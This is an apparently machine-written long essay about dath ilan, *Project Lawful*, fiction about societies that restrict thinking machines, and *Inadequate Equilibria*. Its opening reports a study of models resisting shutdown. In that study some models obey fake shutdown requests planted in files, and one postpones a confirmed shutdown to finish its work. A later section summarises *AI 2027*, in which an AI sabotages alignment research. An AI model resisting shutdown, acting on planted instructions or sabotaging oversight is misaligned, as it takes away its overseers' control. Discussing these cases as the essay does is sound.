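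When Anthropic's Fable 5 couldn't check whether a shutdown request was genuine, its non-compliance on the hardest set rose from 0 to 23 percent. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. An AI that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, so an off-switch needs a way to tell who is pressing it. Dath ilan's list doesn't include this, perhaps because dath ilan assumes only the operators can reach the switch.

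These were coding tasks with little at stake, so the low rates are weak evidence of how an AI would behave if it could gain a lot by resisting. But in some of the failures, the model kept working after being told to stop, like the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice." In one trial, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed it anyway, because it had finished its work but hadn't submitted it. When another request warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi decided to hurry and apply the fix before the budget ran out.

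## Project Lawful: a dath ilani in a world that cannot coordinate

Keltham, the hero of *Project Lawful*, knows nothing about AGI or the Limited Creation. He is eighteen, a bit more selfish than most dath ilani, and sure that Civilization doesn't want more people like him. Civilization pays people to have children if it values their traits, and he doesn't expect it to pay him. He plans to get rich, marry about two dozen women and have 144 children anyway, to prove that everyone has underrated selfishness.

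He is wrong about the offer. TV Tropes' *Project Lawful*, a fan-written guide, quotes a late passage revealing that Civilization would have offered him money when he turned twenty, because he is unusually happy and driven. He dies in a plane crash before anyone can tell him.

He wakes up in Golarion, on a snowy frontier next to the Worldwound, a tear in reality that demons pour out of. There he meets Carissa Sevar, a military wizard from Cheliax. An anonymous review in the *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* (2025) explains how her country came under Hell's rule. A century earlier, the god of humanity had announced the date of his return but apparently died in the attempt, and his empire fell apart. After decades of civil war, Cheliax restored order by pledging itself to Asmodeus, the god of tyranny and lord of Hell. Nobody seriously challenges it now, because no other country has the resources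 to guard the northern frontier against the demons.

Abadar, the god of trade, likes how Keltham thinks about cooperation between selfish people and wants him to teach in Abadar's own country. Abadar gets Asmodeus to agree that Keltham may leave Cheliax if he wishes, and that nobody there will torture him or control his mind. Officials therefore have to keep him there by lying, but only until Cheliax has learned enough to conquer the world. They put Keltham in an archduke's villa with students from a wizard academy, and he teaches them logic, probability and industrial chemistry.

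### A tyranny he can't recognize

Keltham tells Carissa that his world has no afterlife. She suggests putting Asmodeus in touch with dath ilan so that he can collect its people's souls. Keltham is delighted, because he has just been explaining how much two worlds could gain by trading what each knows. Carissa means the suggestion kindly, since she thinks Hell is far better than ceasing to exist.

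Someone from Earth would take the word "Hell" as a warning, but Keltham does not. Iarwain describes dath ilan as "rather innocent in some ways", and Keltham's innocence comes largely from the Great Screen. He has practiced overthrowing a tyranny but has never read about a real one, so he doesn't know how frightened people behave when they pretend to be content.

Keltham knows how to look for a conspiracy. He asks for many books with odd characteristics, which a big library could supply but forgers couldn't write in time. Among the conspirators, a student called Asmodia, whose grasp of probability has been magically improved, uses a wall to track every clue he might have noticed. She measures the clues in bits, and a one-bit clue doubles the odds of a conspiracy.

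Suppose Keltham starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that his hosts are deceiving him. Ten separate slips, each twice as likely if they are deceiving him, would bring him to about even odds. Someone from Earth who had read about police states might start at one chance in nine and would reach even odds after three.

A good excuse makes suspicious behavior weaker evidence of deception, but it is still evidence. Cheliax keeps Keltham in an isolated fortress, supposedly for his safety, after the god of pain appears to try to kidnap him. The danger makes this reasonable, but his hosts would be even more likely to isolate him if they were hiding something.

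The *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* reviewer considers this duel the most flawlessly executed part of the story. TV Tropes calls Keltham's attempts to uncover the truth half-hearted or half-baked. Both descriptions fit someone who is good at testing for a conspiracy but thinks one too unlikely to be worth much effort.

### What surprises him

Keltham notices missing ideas sooner than missing freedom. He is amazed that "coordination failure" takes so many syllables in the local language, and wonders how these people ever talk. Similarly, the narration says a dath ilani would respond to political parties that choose candidates for their members to approve by asking what the voters even thought they were doing.

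Some of the contrast comes from children's games. In one, two dath ilani children solve a puzzle together and win twelve jellychips, but one of them has to work harder. Somebody suggests dividing the jellychips in proportion to how hard each child reports having worked. In Golarion, Keltham's students don't see why the extra work should change anything, and split the jellychips evenly.

Suppose it would take three jellychips to make up for one child's work and one jellychip to make up for the other's. Neither can solve the puzzle alone, so under the Shapley value, a formula for dividing joint gains that Keltham also teaches, both should gain the same amount after subtracting what makes up for their work.

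| Rule | Harder worker gets | Other child gets | Gains after effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to effort | 9 | 3 | 6 and 2 |
| Even split | 6 | 6 | 3 and 5 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 4 and 4 |

The even split is one jellychip away from the Shapley answer, and the dath ilani children's rule is two away. The even split also works when people lie about their effort. The children are still learning, but the example shows that a crude custom can suit a low-trust society better than a clever rule that depends on honesty.

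Cheliax works hard to keep its people from trusting one another. According to notes in Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash*, temple instructors watch for children who seem fond of one another and make them do evil until the feeling goes away. Hell suspends this policy only as part of a bargain with another god. The Chelish dialect has a word for "friend", but people don't use it.

Even so, Cheliax isn't badly run in the way governments on Earth often are. L Rudolf L points out that the organizations in the story are remarkably sane, and that its villains are competent people with terrible goals. Queen Abrogail is often annoyed at how poorly her subjects do their jobs. She objects to most torture in Cheliax because the torturers are venting their anger instead of teaching the victim how to avoid more pain. The story therefore illustrates what fear does to cooperation better than it illustrates ordinary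 bureaucratic failure.

### Taking orders from a cleverer mind

Golarion's gods are far more intelligent than people but can send them only short, unclear messages. In one scene, Irori, a god of self-improvement, tries to tell Carissa to continue on her own path without his help. According to the narration, the message won't come across clearly even though he is trying very hard, because it contradicts what he is the god of.

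A priest in Golarion faces the alignment problem in reverse, because he wants a cleverer being to steer him. He has to work out what a brief instruction means after circumstances have changed. He can fail by following the words too literally, by substituting his own wishes, or by doing what his superiors usually like. When one of Carissa's superiors has her brutally punished, the queen is furious, because the damage could have exposed the deception that Hell currently cares about most.

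Aspexia Rugatonn, the head of Asmodeus's church, understands corrigibility very well and is constantly annoyed that others don't. She shows strong emotion only once, when somebody explains it to her as well as she could have herself. She has roughly the general understanding of corrigibility that dath ilan considers too difficult to build into an emergency AI. But she uses it to serve Hell, so her own corrigibility makes the world worse.

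The comparison leaves out the most dangerous part of the AI problem, because a priest who misunderstands a god can't easily outwit it. L Rudolf L also concedes that Yudkowsky tuned the story's world to make corrigibility and his decision theory important, so ideas that work there may fail in the real world.

People in Cheliax learn to hide heretical thoughts even from themselves, because the authorities read minds and punish any heresy they find. Developers who train an AI to have acceptable-looking thoughts may similarly teach it to disguise its reasoning. Mind reading also makes Keltham's lessons on self-deception dangerous to his students, some of whom discover that they never believed in Asmodeus and can no longer pretend that they do.

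### Keltham threatens to destroy creation

Keltham learns the truth at the end of the sixth thread, *what the truth can destroy*, and leaves Cheliax. Carissa stays, and her superiors order her to train Keepers for Hell. One night she realizes what she is helping to do. She erases the memory, sells her soul to an archdevil for magic and control over certain souls in Hell, and runs away to find Keltham.

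By then Keltham has decided that he would rather destroy everything than let Hell continue. He has become a stock villain of dath ilani fiction, who, according to TV Tropes, wants to end the universe because its suffering outweighs the good in it. Keltham plans to touch the Starstone, which turns mortals into gods, and then use physics unknown in Golarion to build weapons that could destroy creation.

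Pharasma, the goddess who created this world, wants to keep it as it is. The *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* review sets out the conflict as three rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keltham | World improved | World destroyed | World unchanged |
| Carissa | World improved | World unchanged | World destroyed |
| Pharasma | World unchanged | World improved | World destroyed |

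All three prefer an improved world to a destroyed one, but if Pharasma gave in to anyone who could destroy the world, Carissa could get her way by making a threat she would hate to carry out. Pharasma does better by ignoring people like Carissa and bargaining only with someone who would really rather destroy the world than leave it as it is, which the gods have ways of checking.

The reviewer points out that Keltham and Carissa want the same reform, but only Keltham has any bargaining power, purely because he would rather see the world end than stay unreformed. The awkward result is that anyone who wants reform has a reason to acquire the same preference.

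Keltham is miserable about the people he may kill, but for a long time he refuses to dull the feeling, because that would make him more willing to kill them. If he made himself more willing on purpose, Pharasma might treat his offer as extortion. After magic has greatly increased his intelligence, he sets the pain aside and plans to bring it back for the final decision.

Nethys, the god of magic, faces the same restriction. He has seen other versions of these events and wants Keltham to succeed, but he would rather keep the present world than lose it. If Keltham won because of Nethys's help, the other gods would treat Keltham as his pawn and refuse to negotiate. Nethys therefore limits the damage, nudges Keltham to be friendlier, and removes an obstacle only after Keltham has shown that he can overcome it.

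### Carissa's answer

Carissa thinks ceasing to exist is much worse than Hell. Keltham thinks people he destroys may wake up in another world, as he did. She replies that if you vanish from a billion universes and somebody copies you into one more, you have lost almost everything that mattered.

Better odds can't fully settle Carissa and Keltham's disagreement about his risky plan. If Carissa rates an improved world at 100, the present one at 90 and destruction at 0, she should accept the gamble only when the chance of reform is above 90 percent. Keltham ranks the present world below destruction, so he should accept it at any odds.

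In *the meeting of their minds*, which the *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* reviewer regards as the climax, Keltham and Carissa sit in a sealed room where time runs fast and read each other's thoughts. Carissa first looks for a safer way to end Hell but finds none. Keltham offers her all his mental training. She is wary of it because dath ilan designed its techniques to produce dath ilani, and she disagrees with dath ilan about nearly everything important. She thinks dath ilan is a nice place for the people who live there, but she doesn't want it to win. Keltham objects that dath ilan teaches children to rediscover things for themselves so that they become their own people. Carissa would say that this is also one of dath ilan's values.

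She decides to use its techniques only where she can't invent her own quickly enough. The two eventually trust each other enough to go ahead, and both become gods. Keltham announces what he will do if the negotiations fail, and the gods agree to close Hell and stop holding back mortal technology. He then enters long-term stasis to see whether the future will feel less alien to him.

### Should he have acted alone?

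Keltham's threat works, and he doesn't have to carry it out. But he doesn't think a good ending would excuse him. He tells himself that morally he is destroying creation, and that he deserves no credit if a god prevents it. He also knows that a dath ilani in his condition should have a Keeper's help. Without one, he holds himself together by deciding not to fall apart, and regards himself as something built from the remains of the original Keltham.

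In dath ilan, the highest Keeper needed the approval of 324 Representatives for her secret project, while Keltham is prepared to kill trillions of people without asking them. He could argue that Golarion has no such assembly and that asking would have warned his enemies. That might excuse the secrecy, but he is deciding for people who disagree about whether Hell is better than nonexistence. Carissa, for example, would choose Hell, while Asmodia would choose nonexistence.

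Keltham's plan also depends on help that a real person in his position wouldn't have. Pharasma can verify that he isn't bluffing, and Nethys is quietly reducing the damage. On Earth, nobody could reliably tell a sincere Keltham from an extortionist, and giving in to everyone who sounded sincere would be disastrous. The story makes a reasonable case that his threat would work on Pharasma, but a poor case for trusting a single well-trained person with everybody's lives.

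Lintamande's writing strengthens the case against him. One reader on the Goodreads page for *Mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus* says Carissa was so convincing that she weakened the reader's belief that reducing suffering matters most.

### What readers make of it

L Rudolf L found it relaxing, "despite all the hellfire", to read about a world where nearly everyone important is good at their job and the smarter side tends to win. He finds Keltham somewhere between annoying and endearing, and thinks Carissa is by far the best character. The Goodreads reader whom Carissa persuaded also preferred her, calling Keltham "just ok", and wanted more of her point of view near the end.

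The *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* reviewer loved the book but regretted that Yudkowsky wrote more and more of it while lintamande wrote less. His characters tend to sound alike, and her writing had helped hide this. The reviewer also found that the last two threads read like a summary, though the story had grown so complicated that hurrying to the end may have been the best option.

Length is a common complaint. According to the fan-made chapter list on the Glowfic Wiki, the prologue with the plane crash is 365 words long, and Keltham takes another 25,000 words to leave the frontier. One Goodreads reviewer thought the book dragged from about page 3,000 to page 5,200 of the illustrated PDF, and that its sentences were much weaker than its plot. Another complained that the characters keep discussing whether they are in a story, which made it hard to believe anything was at stake.

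Readers also disagree about the lessons. One commenter on Iarwain's announcement said this book and lintamande's other stories had taught them why honesty and trustworthiness matter. Another valued Keltham's way of analyzing an unfamiliar civilization but disliked how much of the book is spent on people working out how to deceive each other.

About half of the book's 51 Goodreads ratings are five stars. One five-star reviewer hated the sex scenes enough to want to warn people away, but thought the rest was so good that others had to read it.

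## Other fictional societies that hold back thinking machines

Writers imagined societies that hold back dangerous inventions centuries before Yudkowsky created dath ilan. The societies differ in what they forbid, how they enforce the ban, whom they tell the reason for it, and whether they think it should ever end.

### Banning machines by argument and by war

The country in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) once had better machines than Victorian England. About four hundred years before the narrator arrives, a professor there wrote a book arguing that machines were evolving and would eventually replace people. He admits that the machines of his day have little consciousness, but points out that molluscs don't have much either, and that machines are changing far faster than animals ever did. He also argues that machines can reproduce even though they need people to build them, just as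 red clover reproduces even though it needs bees.

Butler had first tried out the idea in "Darwin among the Machines", an article for a New Zealand newspaper, a few years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

The professor convinces the Erewhonians, who destroy every invention less than 271 years old. They settle on that cutoff after years of arguing over a laundry mangle, which they finally judge dangerous. Another writer objects that machines are only extra limbs for the people who use them, but he loses the argument. Erewhon punishes illness as a crime, and the law treats anyone who improves a machine as having typhus, one of the worst offenses. The narrator gets into trouble for carrying a watch.

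The ban also leads to a civil war that, by the narrator's account, kills half the population. The opponents of machinery win partly by inventing new weapons. Even people who wanted to get rid of machines couldn't safely give them up while the other side still had them.

In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), a religious commandment forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. It dates from the Butlerian Jihad, a 93-year crusade against computers and thinking machines that ended more than ten thousand years before the story begins. Readers usually take the name as a nod to Samuel Butler. People called Mentats train to do the calculations that computers once did.

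Herbert's reason for the ban differs from Butler's. An old woman of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful religious order, tells the fifteen-year-old hero, Paul, that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but other people with machines then enslaved them. Paul can already recite the commandment against such machines. In the old woman's account, the main danger came from the machines' owners.

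A taboo like this one doesn't depend on a secret, and people who couldn't follow an argument about AI can still obey it. But it gives them no way to tell a dangerous machine from a harmless one, and no discovery would count as a reason to lift it. It also doesn't reach everywhere. Herbert's glossary mentions two planets, Ix and Richese, that escaped the worst of the crusade and still lead in machinery.

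### Scientists who keep secrets

Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627) describes an earlier group similar to dath ilan's Keepers. Sailors land on an unknown island and learn about its research institute, Salomon's House, whose researchers meet to decide which discoveries to publish and swear an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these secrets to the state, but not all.

The House has submarines, new kinds of gunpowder, and some ability to fly. The closest it comes to thinking machines is a collection of moving figures of people and animals. Bacon doesn't reveal which discoveries are secret or why, and he never finished the book. In *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, Benjamin Farrington interprets the secrecy as a way to withhold whatever might cause harm. That is a reasonable guess, since the House makes poisons and cannon, but a guild might require the same oath to protect its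 privileges.

The House forbids its fellows to make their work look more miraculous than it is, because they hate "all impostures, and lies". But a third of the fellows, 12 of the 36 Bacon lists, travel abroad under false nationalities to collect other countries' books and experiments.

The small number of fellows makes the oath much more believable. If each person who knows a secret leaks it once in a thousand years on average, thirty-six fellows would leak about once every 28 years, whereas a secret project with 2 million members would leak about 2,000 times a year. Bacon's fellows also have an easier job than the Keepers, because they only hide what they have found. Nothing in the story suggests that they stop anyone else from looking for the same thing.

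Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) dealt with scientific secrecy five years before his April Fools' post about dath ilan. In it, a human starship meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat most of their own children, and the Super Happy People want to abolish suffering by altering everyone's minds, including those of humans.

Human physicists in this story keep a secret unrelated to AI, which is that the technology used for travel between stars can also make a star explode. They hid it by giving a false value for a physical constant, and the crew finds out because the Baby-Eaters use a different value. In the ending that Yudkowsky calls the true one, the crew blows up the star Huygens to stop the Super Happy People from reaching the rest of humanity. Ships full of evacuated children are still waiting to leave when the star explodes.

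An oath can't stop someone from uncovering the secret by measuring the constant independently. Dath ilan has the same problem with any physicist who calculates how fast a computer could be. The crew also needs the dangerous knowledge in an emergency and has to work it out on the spot. The researchers in dath ilan's Basement are better prepared because they develop the theory of a Limited Creation in advance, without building the machine.

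### Braking in the middle of a race

*AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo with Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), starts with competing companies and countries. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI system Agent-4 does most of its research. By the autumn of 2027, the safety team suspects that Agent-4 is sabotaging work on alignment. OpenBrain's managers hesitate to stop using it because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

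Someone then leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of executives and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

The committee lets AI research continue and doesn't shut Agent-4 down right away. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut the system down.

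Its replacement, Safer-1, thinks in English that people can read. It makes research go 20 times as fast as it would without AI, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Even after this slowdown, a year's progress takes only about 18 days, compared with 5 at the pace of the race.

The American government also shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. In December, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint pause, but neither side trusts the other, and no pause follows. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about six months after the vote. Some people at OpenBrain beg for more time but don't get it.

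Things turn out well for most people because the new AI really is aligned. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their technical assumptions optimistic and don't recommend this path. They wrote the ending to show how people might muddle through with a lot of luck.

Secrecy hinders a slowdown in *AI 2027*, the opposite of its effect in dath ilan. OpenBrain and the government kept Agent-4 from the public and showed foreign allies only obsolete models, and only a leak created the pressure to slow down. If OpenBrain's staff had been as discreet as dath ilani, the committee might never have voted for a slowdown.

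### A delay that governments plan

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments do much better. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains the premise in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. China agrees to a deal partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

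The two governments track down about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect. They stop all large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. In the early 2030s they let companies train stronger systems again, under a limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. They pause once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems to work on alignment under heavy guard.

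People in this world have an obvious reason to put up with the restrictions. The permitted AI makes the economy grow by more than 100 percent in some years, and everyone gets a share of the proceeds. People in dath ilan, by contrast, get slower computers and aren't told why.

The scenario also nearly reverses dath ilan's policy on secrecy. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, would make nearly all AI research public, including the code, though companies would still have to protect the finished models. The planners estimate, very roughly, that about 67 percent of new algorithms would leak to covert projects, compared with 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed sites. They accept this because they worry more about officials making bad rules with nobody outside to correct them. The highest Keeper weighed the same risks and chose secrecy, but she trusted her officials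 and had no rival country.

Alexander doesn't think the delay could last much longer than a decade or two. Treaties collapse, and each side has to assume that the other is training a dangerous AI on the missing 1.5 percent of chips. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let people train one on equipment too small to find.

Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a scenario can't test a policy by assuming the political change the policy needs. Friedman reports that *AI 2040* gives its plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. *AI 2040* also estimates a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed the same in every later decade, the agreement would have about a 1 in 700 chance of lasting a century intact.

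### Waiting until the problem is solved

| Society | What it forbids or limits | Main enforcement | Who knows the reason | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New Atlantis* | Publishing certain discoveries | Oath | Researchers, sometimes the state | Bacon doesn't say |
| *Erewhon* | Recent machines and new inventions | Criminal law | Everyone | About 400 years so far |
| *Dune* | Machines like a human mind | Religion | Widely taught | Over 10,000 years |
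| *Three Worlds Collide* | Knowing how to explode a star | False physics | Some physicists | Until the crew compares notes with aliens |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Use of Agent-4 | Committee vote | Everyone, after a leak | About six months |
| *AI 2040* | AI above an agreed level | Mutual inspection | Everyone | About ten years |
| Dath ilan | Fast progress toward AGI | Secrecy and surveillance | Keepers and the secret project | Until researchers solve alignment |

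As far as readers can tell, dath ilan acts before AGI has hurt anyone, though ordinary dath ilani couldn't confirm this because their history is hidden from them. In *Dune*, by contrast, people ban thinking machines after suffering under them, and in *AI 2027* the committee votes to slow down only after researchers suspect Agent-4 of sabotage. But foresight alone doesn't make dath ilan unusual, since Butler's professor also argues from a danger that hasn't happened yet.

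Dath ilan differs more from Erewhon in its reason for restricting machines. The Erewhonians want to be rid of advanced machines for good, and none of them is trying to work out how to build a safe one. Dath ilan restricts computing to give its researchers time to solve alignment, after which the restrictions will no longer be needed. *AI 2040* has the same aim, as do real treaty proposals such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which allows for a halt lasting decades.

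Dath ilan is the only one of these societies that acts early, hides its reason from nearly everyone, and is willing to wait as long as the research takes. It can wait because it has one government and no foreign rival. The planners in *AI 2040* have to hurry, at least until they have an AI they trust to keep the peace.

If a ban ends when researchers solve a problem, someone also has to decide whether they have solved it. The Erewhonians never face this question, and in *AI 2040* outside scientists can study the evidence and object. In dath ilan, people who have spent their careers inside the project make that decision, and the public won't know that anyone is making it.

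Only *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* start from a situation at all like ours, in which rival companies and governments are already building the technology. *AI 2040* then gives America a far wiser government than it has ever had, which is a large change, though smaller than replacing the whole population with dath ilani. Of the older societies, Erewhon is the most like ours because it already had advanced machines and people willing to fight to keep them. Bacon's islanders live where no other country can find them, and Herbert's empire inherited its ban from people who had already won the war.

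## Civilizational inadequacy and dath ilan as a standard of comparison

Yudkowsky's nonfiction book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which MIRI published in 2017, three years after the April Fools' post, is about when you can reasonably expect to know better than experts and institutions. In its longest dialogue, a Visitor from a better-run world tries to find out why American hospitals are giving babies a fluid that damages their livers. The Visitor's home has leaders called Serious People and prediction markets on policy, so it looks a lot like dath ilan.

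### Inefficient, exploitable, inadequate

Yudkowsky distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. A price is efficient if you can't predict its average movement. Microsoft's share price comes close, because thousands of professionals earn money by correcting even small errors in it.

House prices are different because investors have no way to bet against a particular house. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 professional investors who expect a crash. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. The investors can refuse to buy, but that barely affects the price. Yudkowsky calls this market inefficient but not exploitable, because the investors know the houses cost too much but can't profit from knowing it.

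Adequacy is about whether a society gets what it wants at a price it could afford. A part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken every obvious chance to do that. If such chances remain, it is inadequate at that rate. Civilizational inadequacy is a society's failure to make known, affordable improvements because of how its incentives and institutions fit together.

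One good person often can't fix an inadequate system. Suppose a research project would save many lives but bring the scientist few citations and the funder little prestige. An altruist in either group can't find a partner in the other. If only one group had the wrong priorities, a single altruist in that group could get the project done.

You can sometimes still fix the problem for yourself. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that an ordinary light box didn't help. He searched for a study of using much more light and found none, so he tried it himself by hanging about 130 bright bulbs in their apartment. Her depression mostly went away that winter. Plenty of people compete for money and fame, so he didn't expect the discovery to bring him either, but nobody else was working on his wife's depression.

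### Why the babies kept getting soybean oil

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups:

- The people who make a decision don't benefit from making it well.
- The people who make it can't get the information they need, or can't tell whether to trust it.
- Everyone is doing the best they can given what everyone else does, although they would all be better off if they switched together.

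A Nash equilibrium is an arrangement in which nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. In the third group, a better equilibrium exists, but people can't get to it. The dilemma of the two farmers is different because each could still gain by raiding after both had agreed to hold back.

His main example involves all three causes. Some newborns can't digest food, so doctors feed them through a vein. The standard American fluid used soybean oil as its fat, and many of the babies developed liver disease. In an early comparison of babies who already had the disease, 18 of 49 on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, as did 4 of 42 on fish oil. Europeans could buy a fish-oil product called Omegaven, but American doctors needed special permission to use it.

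The Visitor keeps suggesting ways this could have been put right. Cecie, a cynical economist, explains why each one fails.

| Possible remedy | Why it fails, according to Cecie | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public outrage | So many people are demanding attention that listeners can't tell which alarms are true | Information |
| A large, convincing study | Whoever ran it would get little credit, because the credit goes to the original discoverer | Decision-makers don't benefit |
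| Better scientific journals | Scientists need the prestigious journals to get hired, and the best papers keep those journals prestigious | Bad equilibrium |
| Competition between hospitals | Most hospitals don't publish their results, so patients can't pick the better ones | Information |
| Electing different politicians | A vote for a third party is usually wasted, so voters choose between the same two | Bad equilibrium |

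Fixing one row wouldn't save the babies. If a donor paid for a large study, many doctors would never hear about it.

A third character, Simplicio, says the reason is that people are cowards and sheep. Cecie replies that hardly anyone knows enough to object. She guesses that about one person in ten thousand both understands the chemistry of the fats and distrusts the FDA, which approves American medicines. Most of those people haven't heard about the babies.

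The real history was messier than the dialogue. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed it in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, mostly from a speech by Kathleen Gura, the hospital pharmacist who did the most to get Omegaven approved. She first obtained it in 2002 for a child with a soy allergy, and the FDA gave permission within 48 hours. In 2004, her team used it on a baby who was dying of liver disease, and he recovered. But colleagues told her that everyone knew the fats weren't to blame, and funders turned down almost twenty grant proposals. The manufacturer didn't apply for American approval until 2012, because the disease was rare and the product was cheap. The FDA approved it in 2018.

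The blogger Kevin Drum read the same speech and concluded, in *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA*, that critics had blamed the wrong people. By his account, the FDA had helped Gura at nearly every step, and its own review took six years, not sixteen. Alexander replied in *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* by imagining a False Data Administration that had to approve every news article, where approval took ten years and cost $100 million. If a reporter found lead in a city's water, kind, hardworking officials would help her with the forms, but the city would not learn about the lead for ten years.

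Alexander's reply fits Yudkowsky's definition, since a system can be inadequate even when every official in it does a good job. But Gura's speech undermines the idea that everyone knew the remedy. For several years, most specialists doubted the remedy, and the evidence for it came from some mice and a handful of patients. Bad incentives caused part of the delay and ordinary disagreement about weak evidence caused part of it, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

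### The reviews

Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), written when the book came out, calls it theodicy with the invisible hand of the market in God's place. Theodicy is the branch of theology that tries to explain why a good God allows evil. The review also calls the book a self-conscious defense of its author's arrogance. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, picked out the review's example of Facebook. Even if all your friends hated it, none would leave until they expected the others to leave too.

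The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, loved the book but doubted that most failures need such an elaborate explanation. About two-thirds of the time, he wrote, his own fights with bureaucracies had ended at an "empty skull", a single person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. Simplicio makes a cruder version of this argument in the book's dialogue, and Cecie answers that incentives explain what people do without assuming they are unusually bad. Her answer shows that incentives could be the cause, but Aaronson was describing cases where he had looked for such a cause and hadn't found one.

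A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), defends the outside view, the practice of judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out. Yudkowsky thinks this fails when a situation is really new. The reviewer trusts the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who says the best forecasters search for comparable cases even when an event looks unique.

The book's main answer to this sort of criticism is the example of the Bank of Japan. Yudkowsky had decided, after reading economics bloggers he trusted, that the bank was creating too little money. Its governors didn't earn more if Japan grew, and no outsider could profit by correcting them, so he saw no strong reason to assume they were right. Then the bank changed course and the economy grew by 2.3 percent. One reader was unconvinced and pointed out that Japan's output per working-age adult had grown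 by 1.4 percent a year through its bad years, compared with 2.0 percent in the United States.

### From babies to AGI

In 2022, Yudkowsky applied the same kind of analysis to AGI in two widely read posts. "Death with Dignity," published on April 1, announced that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and proposed that people work to improve the odds anyway. Yudkowsky measured "dignity" in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the odds of survival. Going from 1 chance in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds about one bit, and so does going from 50 percent to 67 percent. Useful work therefore counts on this scale even when failure is almost certain.

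One popular reply said that helping humanity die with dignity amounted to giving up, whatever the odds. Other readers were relieved to stop pretending that some plan was bound to work.

"AGI Ruin", the June post that led to the corrigibility challenge, is mostly a list of technical reasons to expect disaster. But it also describes what Yudkowsky thinks a surviving world would look like, and the description is close to dath ilan, though the post doesn't use the name. People in the surviving world would have started earlier, and about half of those going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. It would be normal for a clever person to point out a problem that might kill everyone.

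Soares wrote that year that humanity could overturn all his pessimism by becoming much more competent about AGI than it seemed to be about everything else. A reader concluded that people should work on making humanity more competent. Another person thought LessWrong existed for this purpose, and a third said that, if so, LessWrong was "a laughable failure".

Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence using anything like current methods, it will kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90 percent of the book. Others complained that it leans on parables and offers no falsifiable theory.

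The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the critics, still called the current situation crazy in a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and said that having the option to slow AI down later would be extremely valuable.

### What the comparison adds

Dath ilan lets readers see this shortfall without first learning economics. Kwa's collection puts the highest Keeper's emergency session next to Yudkowsky's view that Earth will probably fail. David Udell quotes the passage about the city that wakes up with a pharaoh, which leaves readers to consider what questions we have never asked.

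*Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs*, a LessWrong essay, argues that you need to read about a world without "Moloch" to grasp how strong it is in ours. Moloch is Alexander's name for the forces that keep people in arrangements nobody wants. The essay suggests that a fairly small number of people who have read this material could start a rapid improvement in how humanity coordinates. One commenter called reading dath ilan "a hell of an entry cost" and thought there should be an easier way to explain the benefits.

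The method works on some things. Having to guess which candidates other voters like before you choose your own seems normal until the Visitor reacts with disbelief. But real successes can show that we could do better, while an invented country can't, because its author decides what is possible there. Cecie mentions a real success in which anesthesiologists began tracking what happened to their patients, adopted some simple monitoring standards, and cut their fatality rate by a factor of one hundred. Surgeons and hospital managers could fairly ask themselves why they hadn't done the same.

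### Is it bad incentives or honest disagreement?

Applied to AGI, the comparison becomes an argument that our society is at fault:

1. A competent society facing this danger would stop trying to build AGI until it knew how to do so safely.
2. Our society hasn't stopped.
3. The cause is bad incentives, and reasonable disagreement about the danger doesn't explain it.
4. Our society is therefore inadequate.

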